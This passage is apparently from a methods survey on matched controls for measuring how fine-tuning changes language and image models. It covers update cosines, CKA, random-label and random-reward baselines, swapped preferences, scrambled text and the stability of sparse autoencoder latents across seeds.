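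Fine-tuning on different kinds of data apparently writes to some of the same directions without making the same change. On Qwen, the overlap between different kinds of data is about two thirds of the overlap between seeds, but the cosines contradict the idea that much of an update is common to all fine-tuning. The two measures can disagree because overlap ignores signs and which input pattern each output direction responds to. For example, an update and its exact opposite have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1.

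When two updates are equal in size, their cosine equals the shared fraction of their squared movement, the quantity calculated earlier for image classifiers. Two instruction runs share 19% of their squared movement on Qwen and 42% on SmolLM2, while an instruction run and a Wikipedia run share less than 1%. The two instruction runs had 19% of their training examples in common, which may account for some of their agreement. But the two Wikipedia runs had only 1% in common and still shared 8% of their squared movement on Qwen and 33% on SmolLM2. In these models, the training data has a large effect on the signed direction of an update but little effect on its concentration.

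### Controls for activations and features

Few studies apply a matched control to activations, and no published comparison of sparse-dictionary features appears to include one. The closest example for activations keeps the text the same and changes the training objective.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, trained a French language model further on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text. The model had originally been trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. One run switched to predicting the next token, then returned to predicting hidden words for the final billion tokens. The control predicted hidden words throughout, with the same data, optimizer and schedule. The two models diverged by 56.5%, measured as 1 − CKA. Two runs of the control recipe with different seeds diverged by 49.7%, so seven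 eighths of the divergence between the two models could be rerun noise.

The average doesn't show how the difference varies by layer. Touchent and de la Clergerie divided each layer's divergence between the two recipes by its divergence between seeds. The ratio was between 5 and 44 in the lowest eight layers but near 1 in the middle and later layers, which changed heavily under either recipe. Since a divergence can't exceed 100%, a ratio of 44 means that the divergence between seeds in that layer was at most 2.3%.

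Those low layers mattered for performance. The detour raised the average score on eight biomedical tasks from 58.9% to 61.6%. Freezing the lowest eight layers during the detour reduced the score to 59.3%, while freezing the middle layers instead reduced it only to 61.2%. Comparing only with the starting checkpoint would have drawn attention to the later layers, where the new objective had hardly any effect of its own.

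The two control runs may underestimate the seed noise, because they read the data in the same order and differed only in which words and connections the training randomly hid. The divergences also average over three samples of test texts, not over repeated training runs, so the seven-point gap in the overall average is weak evidence on its own.

A measure can also be so sensitive that every control reaches its maximum. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. A linear classifier could tell which version had produced a given activation, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.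 When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random subsets of data unrelated to correctness, the AUC was again 0.99 to 1.00, from the first layer onwards. A classifier can separate two models using any slight but consistent offset between their activations, whatever the models learned.

After that result, only the direction of the difference could be evidence about honesty. The direction separating the two control versions had an average absolute cosine of 0.02 to 0.05 with the direction separating correct from incorrect training. These values are low, but the 0.038 measured in Llama-3.1-8B is about three times the 0.012 expected for two random directions in its 4,096-dimensional activation space, so the two differences are mostly but not entirely separate.

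Mixing ordinary text into the training data is another way to separate content from amount. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models fine-tuned on a single topic, such as documents stating a false fact. The average difference in activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on the first few tokens of unrelated text, often reveals the topic. Adding one ordinary pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened this trace considerably. With two ordinary texts per document, text generated by amplifying the difference resembled the fine-tuning data about as much as the baseline did. The number of fine-tuning documents stayed at 40,000, so total training tripled while the trace shrank. More training therefore can't explain the trace, and the one-sided data is the likelier cause. The extra text also made some models learn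 the false facts less well, so part of the weakening may reflect less learning.

### Controls for behaviour

Matched controls are more established in studies of behaviour than in studies of internals. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) examined whether training a model to reduce one risk, such as privacy leaks, increases others. In four cases where another risk rose sharply, they also fine-tuned the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used the same learning rate, number of steps, batch size and broad choice of which weights to update as in the risk-reducing training.

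| Training and starting model | Risk measured | Change after defence | Change after control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy defence, Llama-3.2-1B | Compliance with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Fairness defence, Llama-3.2-1B | Poor judgement of privacy violations | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Fairness defence, Llama-3.1-8B | Poor judgement of privacy violations | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Fairness defence, Gemma-2-2B | Compliance with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

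In two cases, harmless mathematics training reproduced about a third of the increase. Without the control, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the defence. The comparison probably favours the defences somewhat, because Meng and colleagues chose cases in which the defence had already shown a large increase, and some of that increase may have been chance. The five runs behind each score differed only in the random choices made in generating answers, so they don't measure how much another run of the control training would differ. To measure changes in internals, Meng and colleagues compared the neurons of interest with other neurons in the same layers of the defended model, which can't show what harmless training would have done to the neurons of interest.

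A control can resemble the training under study much more closely than mathematics resembles a privacy defence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave more widely. Nearly every harmful dataset has a control with the same prompts, subject and format, so that only the answers differ. This isolates the effect of the answers, whereas a control on ordinary text would also include the effects of the prompts and the chat format. The controls caused almost no change overall, but a Ministral model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. A researcher who ran only that control would have reached the wrong conclusion.

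### Matching a reinforcement learning stage

RL differs from continued pretraining on ordinary text because the model generates its own training data and the reward determines how much each answer counts. Matching the two by token count is also difficult, because many RL answers may contribute nothing to training. GRPO, a common RL method, scores several answers to the same prompt relative to each other, so they provide no training signal if they all earn the same reward.

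One alternative is supervised training on the model's own answers, without filtering them by reward. This matches the source of the data, but it contains nothing to learn. For a model $\pi_\theta$ that samples answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

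because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual batches still have nonzero gradients, and AdamW turns that noise into steps of ordinary length. This control therefore measures aimless drift. If the researcher keeps reusing answers from the starting checkpoint, the average gradient instead pulls the model back towards that checkpoint, and the control will move even less.

*TMS* (2026) proposes supervised training that uses no reward but keeps the target answers close to what the model currently produces, whereas in ordinary SFT the targets stay fixed as the model changes. As a control for RL, the *TMS* method could help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of a model learning from its own outputs.

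Another approach is to compare training runs that change the model's outputs by the same amount. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models on mathematics or programming, with SFT or with RL, and measured 15 aspects of behaviour such as refusal and truthfulness. SFT moved the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average and RL by 1.5. SFT also reduced the distance between the average activations for opposite examples of several concepts, such as refusal, while RL largely preserved it. Because RL changed behaviour less, this doesn't show that RL changes the internals less than SFT does for the same change in behaviour.

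Elcock and colleagues also ran SFT with a penalty for departing from the starting model's output probabilities. On two of the models, the strongest penalty cut the average change in behaviour from 4.7 to 2.3 points. In one of these models, the distance for refusal rose from 87% of its original value under a weak penalty to 92% under stronger ones. At least part of the difference between SFT and RL therefore seems to come from how far each moves the outputs. To match SFT to RL properly, one would tune the penalty until both methods changed the outputs equally and then compare the activations.

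Such a match may not be unique, however. During SFT, some behaviours moved away from their original level and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from the starting model. Two checkpoints from the same run could therefore match RL on one of these behaviours but have considerably different activations.

### Published checkpoints as a substitute

Published pretraining checkpoints allow a comparison that needs no new training. If a similarity score falls to 0.94 over fine-tuning, one can check how far it falls between two neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. Such checkpoints exist for some models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) repeats one analysis at 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies CKA to the layers of three Pythia sizes in a study of mid-training.

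The interval between two pretraining checkpoints rarely contains the same amount of training as the fine-tuning run it is compared with. Later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and each step covers about two million tokens. Altaf's instruction run on Qwen took 1,840 steps on roughly five million tokens, so a Pythia interval has about 400 times as many tokens but only about half as many steps. The learning rate will usually differ too. If fine-tuning starts from the final checkpoint, there is no later one, so the comparison has to use the interval before it.

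It can also be hard to identify the checkpoint a model was trained from. The OLMo 2 1B base release turned out to be unrelated to the SFT model, whose likely parent is a mid-training checkpoint. Altaf found that this checkpoint had a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model, while the final checkpoints of two other mid-training runs, which the developers didn't use, had cosines of 0.991. A cosine above 0.99 therefore shows that two checkpoints are closely related, but not by itself that one was trained from the other.

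Because of these mismatches, neighbouring checkpoints are most useful as a baseline when fine-tuning changes the model more than the pretraining between them did. If five million tokens of fine-tuning changed a layer more than two billion tokens of pretraining did at a higher learning rate, the amount of training would be a poor explanation for the change. A smaller change would mean little, since pretraining used far more text and larger steps.

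## Training on random labels and other data with nothing to learn

Continued pretraining on ordinary text removes the content under study but puts other content in its place. A stricter control keeps the inputs, the recipe and the amount of training the same, and breaks only the link between inputs and targets. In image classification, the researcher can assign the labels at random. In preference training, they can swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, and in RL, they can assign rewards at random. The resulting model can't have learned a general rule connecting inputs to targets, because there is none, but its internals may still have changed a great deal.

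### Memorizing random labels

The idea comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. One network still reached 100% accuracy on its training images, so it had evidently memorized the entire training set. On new images it reached 9.8%, about what guessing would give, while the same network trained on correct labels reached 85.8%. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

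Zhang and colleagues were studying generalization, but their method is also an attractive control for measuring changes in a network's internals. They describe it as "solely a data transformation", because the network, the optimizer and the images all stay the same. However, the loss takes longer to start falling with random labels, so after the same number of steps a network has fitted them less well than correct ones. A researcher must therefore choose whether to compare the runs at the same number of steps or at the same training accuracy.

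Memorization was possible because each image kept its random label through many passes over the data. If the labels change on every pass, or if the model sees each example only once, the model can do no better than learn how common each label is. Measuring the effect of memorization therefore requires a control with many passes over the same labels, since a control with one pass mostly measures the effect of noisy gradients.

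Networks trained on random labels can still learn something useful from the inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) show mathematically that this training aligns the principal components of a network's weights with those of the images. Networks trained this way later learned new tasks faster than untrained networks, even after accounting for the scale of their weights.

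### Random labels before and after pretraining

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, used random labels to make CKA scores easier to interpret. Their network had four convolutional blocks and an output layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and repeated every run with five seeds.

They varied the randomness in steps. With $D$ classes numbered from 0 to $D-1$, an image of class $y$ gets the label

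$$y_d=(y+Y)\bmod D$$

where $Y$ is a random whole number from 0 to $d$, each equally likely. If $d=0$, all labels are correct. If $d=4$ and there are ten classes, an image of class 7 gets the label 7, 8, 9, 0 or 1. If $d=9$, the label is completely random. With equally common classes, a label carries $\log_2(D/(d+1))$ bits of information about the true class, which is 3.3 bits for $d=0$, one bit for $d=4$ and none for $d=9$.

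When the network started from random weights, more randomness led to less change, especially in the early layers. With only a few randomly labelled images, little changed except the last layer, but earlier layers changed too when there were more images.

Starting from pretrained weights reversed the result. Goerttler and Obermayer pretrained the network on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images it hadn't seen. The more random the new labels were, the more the representations changed. Completely random labels changed the pretrained network more than they changed an untrained one. In another run, they shifted every label by a fixed number, so that every image of class 3 might be labelled 5.

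| Fine-tuning data | Change in early layers | Fine-tuned network is more similar to |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | Hardly any | Pretrained network |
| CIFAR-10, shifted labels | Some | Pretrained network |
| SVHN, correct labels | Some | Pretrained network |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | Most | Random initialization |

To fit random labels, a pretrained network must separate images of the same class, which pretraining had taught it to group together. It can adapt to shifted labels by reassigning its outputs, and these changed the early layers much less. Yet shifted labels contradict the pretrained network on every image and start at a higher loss, so contradiction alone doesn't explain why random labels cause so much change. For example, suppose the pretrained network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. Its average loss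 starts at 0.2 with correct labels, 3.4 with random labels and 3.8 with shifted labels, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network that gives every class the same probability.

Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that the network unlearned the structure from pretraining. The CKA scores fit this explanation, but they don't show that the weights moved back towards their initial values. An untrained network has no class structure, so any network that loses its class structure may come to resemble it. Comparing the fine-tuned network with a different random initialization would help distinguish these possibilities. If the fine-tuned network were just as similar to that initialization as to its own, it would only have become more like untrained networks in general.

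### Why random labels do not provide a floor

Random labels changed pretrained networks more than meaningful training did. The change they cause therefore can't be treated as the amount that training causes when nothing is learned, and subtracted from the change under study. Suppose fine-tuning on real labels lowers a layer's CKA with its starting checkpoint from 1 to 0.94, and the same training with random labels lowers it to 0.80. Subtraction would give the real labels an effect of 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14, but an amount of learning can't be negative.

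The comparison can still show whether the information in the labels affected the size of the change. If the real-label run ends at 0.94, the possible results are these:

| Score after random-label training | Conclusion, if the difference exceeds rerun noise |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | The inputs and the procedure alone don't cause a change as large as the real one, so the information in the labels contributed to it |
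| 0.80 | The information in the labels made the change smaller, but the real change isn't necessarily small or superficial |

If random labels also end at 0.94, the researcher should compare the two fine-tuned models with each other, as with any matched control.

None of these results shows whether a change was useful, because a small change can matter a great deal for the network's task and a large one can be useful only for memorization.

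### Can the similarity score detect random labels?

When a comparison finds no difference between networks trained on real and random labels, the similarity measure may also have failed to detect one. The ReSi benchmark tests whether measures can detect such differences. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five models, each group on labels with a different degree of randomness, then checked whether each measure gave higher scores to two models from the same group than to two from different groups. They compared only the last hidden layer.

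They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair scores higher than every mixed pair. Three groups of five contain 105 pairs, 30 of them from the same group, so a measure that ordered the pairs at random would score about 0.29. The results for one graph network, one language model (BERT) and one image classifier included these:

| Measure | Graph network | Language model | Image classifier |
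|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| PWCCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Aligned cosine | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

Aligned cosine rotates one representation to fit the other and then averages the cosines between the two vectors for each input. It separated the language models almost perfectly but did poorly on the image classifiers, where CKA and neighbour overlap were perfect. A measure's success on one kind of network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

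A measure that detects random labels may still get a middling score. The test assumes that models trained on equally random labels resemble each other, but two models that memorize different random labels may have little in common. If a measure put all ten pairs of correctly labelled models first and ordered the other 95 pairs at random, it would score about 0.6, close to CKA's result for BERT. The BERT models also came from different pretraining runs, which adds noise that a comparison starting from one checkpoint wouldn't have. CKA may therefore be better at detecting random labels between training stages than its score of 0.59 suggests.

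Each repeat of a random-label control should use newly drawn labels, because runs that share the same random labels could agree just from memorizing the same answers. Before trusting a null result, the researcher should also check that the measure can distinguish runs trained on random labels from runs trained on real ones in at least one layer.

### Swapped preferences

Altaf built a similar control for DPO. One run trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 real preference pairs. The control used the same pairs, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. The prompts, answers and amount of training were identical, but there was no overall preference to learn.

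As intended, the control did not learn the preferences. It favoured the preferred answer on 51% of about 190 new pairs, compared with 65% and 74% for two runs on real preferences. Yet the updates were the same size and had almost the same stable rank, 0.055 for the control and 0.053 for the first real run, against 0.436 for noise. The concentration of the DPO update is therefore no evidence that the model learned preferences. However, there was only one control run on one model, and the real runs learned preferences only modestly, so stronger training might produce a clearer difference.

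Stable rank and the overlap of strongest directions don't depend on sign, so they can't detect that swapping a pair reverses the direction in which it initially pushes the weights. Detecting that requires a signed measure such as the cosine.

| Pair of updates | Training pairs in common | Overlap of strongest directions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real runs | 16% | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| First real run and control | 100% | 0.27 | 0.040 |
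| Second real run and control | 16% | not reported | 0.001 |

The overlap is nearly the same in the first two rows, but the cosine falls by half. The third row is a fairer comparison with the first, because in both rows the two runs share 16% of their training pairs. The cosine falls almost to zero in that comparison.

Shared training examples could in principle explain all of this difference, so it doesn't measure how much of the update encodes general preferences. If each update were the sum of equal, unrelated contributions from its training pairs, two real runs with 16% of their pairs in common would have a cosine of 0.16, which is more than the observed 0.084. The pairs that a real run shares with the control would add roughly nothing to their cosine, because half of them push the two updates in opposite directions. Comparing two real runs with no training pairs in common would settle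 the matter. For now, the accuracy on new pairs is better evidence of general learning than the cosine.

### Scrambled text

For ordinary language-model training, Altaf removed most of the structure by scrambling the order of the words within each Wikipedia document. The resulting updates were at least as large as those from the original text and much more concentrated:

| Model and text | Size of update | Stable rank | Energy in strongest direction |
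|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, original | 12.1 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, scrambled | 12.3 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M, original | 17.4 | 0.020 | 9.6% |
| SmolLM2-360M, scrambled | 20.8 | 0.009 | 21.0% |

On both models, training on scrambled text produced updates with the lowest stable rank of any training data, so a concentrated update is not a sign that a model has learned something meaningful. Weights can also move when the model fits the data poorly. On Qwen, the average training loss was 5.4 on scrambled text and 2.2 on the original, but the updates were nearly the same size.

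It is unclear why scrambled text has this effect. Altaf tested whether the strongest directions mainly make frequent tokens more likely. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the correlation between a direction's effect on each token and the token's frequency averaged 0.33 for scrambled text, but it was 0.25 for instruction data and 0.19 for code, whose updates were much less concentrated. Each model had only one scrambled run, although the difference from ordinary text is far larger than the differences between seeds in the other runs.

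Scrambled text also leaves a model something to learn. It preserves word frequencies, and because the words stay within their documents, a model can still learn that "orbit" and "telescope" tend to occur together. On Qwen, the updates from original and scrambled text had a cosine of 0.068, not far below the 0.080 between two Wikipedia runs that shared hardly any text. On SmolLM2, the values were 0.100 and 0.329. A comparison with scrambled text therefore isolates the effect of word order, not of all language learning.

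### Random rewards

In RL, the equivalent control rewards each answer by coin toss. Because the reward is independent of the answer, the average gradient is a constant multiple of the one from training on the model's own unfiltered answers, which is zero. This suggests that training would cause aimless drift and no improvement.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of random rewards on accuracy depends heavily on the starting checkpoint. They trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with random rewards for 500 RL steps on newly generated school arithmetic problems. Runs from the end of pretraining gained 4.3 percentage points on average, while runs from a checkpoint five billion tokens into mid-training gained 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs from that later checkpoint reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across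 twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

The coin tosses contained no information about which answers were correct, but the prompts still indicated the kind of task. Mao and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random updates may sometimes strengthen useful behaviour that the model can already produce and that the prompt elicits.

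Other explanations remain in dispute. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), one group reported large gains from random rewards for Qwen-Math models on the MATH500 benchmark, a second attributed the gains to test problems that the models had memorized, and a third found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline. Memorization can't fully explain the OLMo gains, because they were measured on newly generated problems.

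Random-reward RL therefore controls for information about correctness, but the model may still become much better at the task. Results also vary widely between seeds, so one random-reward run is a poor baseline.

Coin-toss rewards also follow a different pattern from real rewards. Suppose a method such as GRPO compares eight answers per prompt, and so learns nothing when all eight rewards are equal. Once 90% of answers earn a real reward, all eight rewards are equal on 43% of prompts. With a fair coin, they are equal on fewer than 1%, so the random-reward run gets far more updates that have any effect than the real-reward run does.

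*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a closer match, called a yoked control. One copy of a model receives rewards that depend on its answers, and a second copy receives the same sequence of rewards whatever it answers, so both have the same reward rate at every stage of training. In this experiment, each copy also received a small penalty for one of its possible answers, so even the yoked copy had something to learn. A control with no signal would have to omit this penalty.

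The yoked experiment was designed to compare how fast the copies learn later, not how their internals change. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after RL with rewards unrelated to sound reasoning. Using benchmark problems that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, they argued that layers 18–20 trigger the recall of memorized answers. When they restored the original MLP weights in these three layers, accuracy on such problems from MATH-500 fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring them in layers 21 and 22 lowered it by only 6 points. But the drop per layer was 4 points in the first case and 3 in the second, so the evidence that layers 18–20 are special is weaker than the totals suggest.

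These experiments compare the trained model with its base model, so they can't show whether RL with correct rewards would have changed the same layers. Yan and colleagues do report that correct, incorrect and random rewards all improved performance on the same subset of questions in LiveMathBench, a benchmark they consider free of memorized problems. At least on those questions, the improvement seems to come from something the training runs share, such as practice with the answer format. Restoring the same layers in a model trained with correct rewards would show whether the runs also share the internal changes.

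## How much sparse dictionaries differ from one training run to the next

Random labels and random rewards affect the model under study, but the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to compare features adds its own noise, because retraining it on the same activations gives partly different latents. Published match rates between retrained SAEs range from 30% to more than 90%, depending on the SAE's type, width and training, so no single figure can serve as a general noise level.

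### Why two dictionaries can disagree

Paulo and Belrose point out that an SAE's training objective has many local optima, and that the initial weights influence which one training reaches.

Two dictionaries can differ even if both reconstruct the same activations perfectly. Suppose that some of a model's activations lie in a plane. One dictionary has directions at 0°, 120° and 240° in that plane, and another has directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, but either dictionary can still reconstruct every point in the plane exactly by combining at most two neighbouring directions. But every direction in one dictionary is 60° from the nearest direction in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the match rate is zero.

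Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. They created 100 known features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. They then trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest latents for each input, from several seeds. Latents for the 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

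Real dictionaries also seem to divide up the same directions in different ways. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs with different seeds on the language model Pythia-70M and wrote each decoder vector of one SAE as a positive combination of a few decoder vectors from another. Only 20% of them needed just one vector. Li also used such combinations to translate a table of how latents in one layer influence latents in the next. The translation scored 0.57, where 1 is exact, compared with 0.22 when each latent could have only one counterpart.

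Agreement between runs also depends on the number of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 true features. With 160 latents, the best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between two SAEs was only 0.77. Several latents can represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs end up with different ones. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, the average fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between SAEs, because no SAE had enough latents for every feature.

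### Matching latents step by step

Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, have three latents each, with these cosines between them:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the closest latent in B. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and both pass the 0.7 threshold, so the match rate is 2/3. The Hungarian algorithm uses each latent only once and maximizes the total cosine. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 1.55. Swapping the partners of A1 and A2 raises it to 1.60, so the algorithm selects that pairing. Only A2 now passes the threshold, and the match rate falls to 1/3. A1 is paired with B2, even though its cosine with B1 is the highest in the table.

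In real dictionaries, such conflicts are rare enough that the two methods agree closely. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matches with either method. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods matched nearly identical sets of latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. The choice of vectors can matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors, while Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule also uses encoder vectors.

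A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46°, so two matched latents can still be quite different. The threshold is a convention, but it has some support in the data. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of matched latents fell into two groups, one high and one low. Song and colleagues had a language model write explanations for matched latents and rate from 1 to 10 how similar they were in meaning. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and no more than 4.1 in any lower range. But only 20 pairs were rated per range, and the top range includes pairs below the 0.7 threshold.

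Song and colleagues report the average cosine after one-to-one matching instead of a match rate. The two numbers aren't interchangeable. If 75% of latents have a cosine of 0.95 with their partners and the other 25% have 0.35, the average is 0.80 and the match rate is 75%. If every latent has a cosine of 0.69, the average falls only to 0.69, but the match rate falls to zero.

### The chance level of a match

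Shuffling inputs doesn't provide a chance level here, because the cosine between two decoder vectors doesn't involve any inputs. One can use random directions instead. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. A latent has $F$ possible partners, and the largest of $F$ independent normal values is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the average, so

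$$\text{best cosine by chance}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

In Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the best cosine expected by chance among 32,768 latents is about 0.16. In Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents, it is about 0.08. A cosine of 0.7 in 768 dimensions would be 19 standard deviations above the chance average, so the chance match rate is effectively zero. The average matched cosine, however, would still be about 0.16 in Pythia-160M if the dictionaries had no agreement.

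These values assume that latents can point in any direction. If the latents of both dictionaries lay in the same 50-dimensional subspace, the highest cosine expected by chance among 32,768 latents would be about 0.5. A stricter baseline uses random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, so they are more likely to point where the activations vary most.

Nearly any match rate beats chance, so rates between retrained dictionaries are the more useful reference.

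### Match rates between seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using eight billion tokens for each. The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights, yet they shared just 42% of their latents. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

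After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine, an average of about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have remained unmatched. Latents therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The unmatched share fell only slowly with each additional SAE, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

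Common latents reappear more reliably than rare ones. In the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, the rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most common had 0.96. A study's match rate can therefore depend considerably on whether it counts rare latents. But Paulo and Belrose found some frequently active latents without a match, so frequency doesn't reliably show whether a latent will reappear.

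Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in a chosen run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of those runs, but most latents had matches in either nearly all of them or almost none. The researchers call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

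The 75% and 42% figures come from studies that used different models, dictionary widths, places in the network and matching rules. The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairing hardly affected the result in either study, so it can't explain the gap. No experiment has separated the effects of the other differences.

### What affects the match rate

The type of SAE has a large effect, as these results on GPT-2 show. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

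| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

A ReLU SAE keeps every positive activation but is penalized during training for using many latents, while JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. The ReLU dictionaries are the most stable, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately than the others do with a similar number of active latents. Among the TopK dictionaries, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction and reduces stability. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement between runs was lower with more active latents and higher in SAEs with a ReLU-style penalty. They cite earlier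 work that reported matches for over 90% of latents in smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2.

Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SAE types. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs had the highest average matched cosine, about 0.80, ahead of ReLU SAEs. Their ReLU dictionaries contained many rare latents with poor matches, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues may have avoided this problem by training their ReLU dictionaries with an extra loss that brings unused latents back into use. Song and colleagues also tuned each type for the highest consistency, so their 0.80 better reflects a well-tuned SAE than one with arbitrary settings.

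Dictionary width has no consistent effect on agreement between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of unstable latents from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2. A noise level measured at one width or in one layer therefore can't safely be used for another.

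### What the unstable latents contain

To test how much unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen latents and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, which more than offset the stable ones being active 2.4 times as often. Switching off the stable latents still did far more damage.

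The automatic explanations of stable and unstable latents also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with particular letters, and typical stable ones respond to expressions such as "no longer". Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

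Even so, unstable latents from different runs have much in common as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the strongest directions among one SAE's unstable decoder vectors accounted for nearly as much of another SAE's unstable vectors as that SAE's own strongest directions did. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents in one SAE also worked almost as well on another. The runs therefore appear to cover much the same region of activation space but divide it into different latents.

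However, this region is large. By effective rank, the unstable latents use about 60–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable ones. The plane in the artificial example is much simpler, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

The unstable latents still seem useful. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But the training also moved some latents towards directions that reappeared less often, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

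### Training budget and shared initialization

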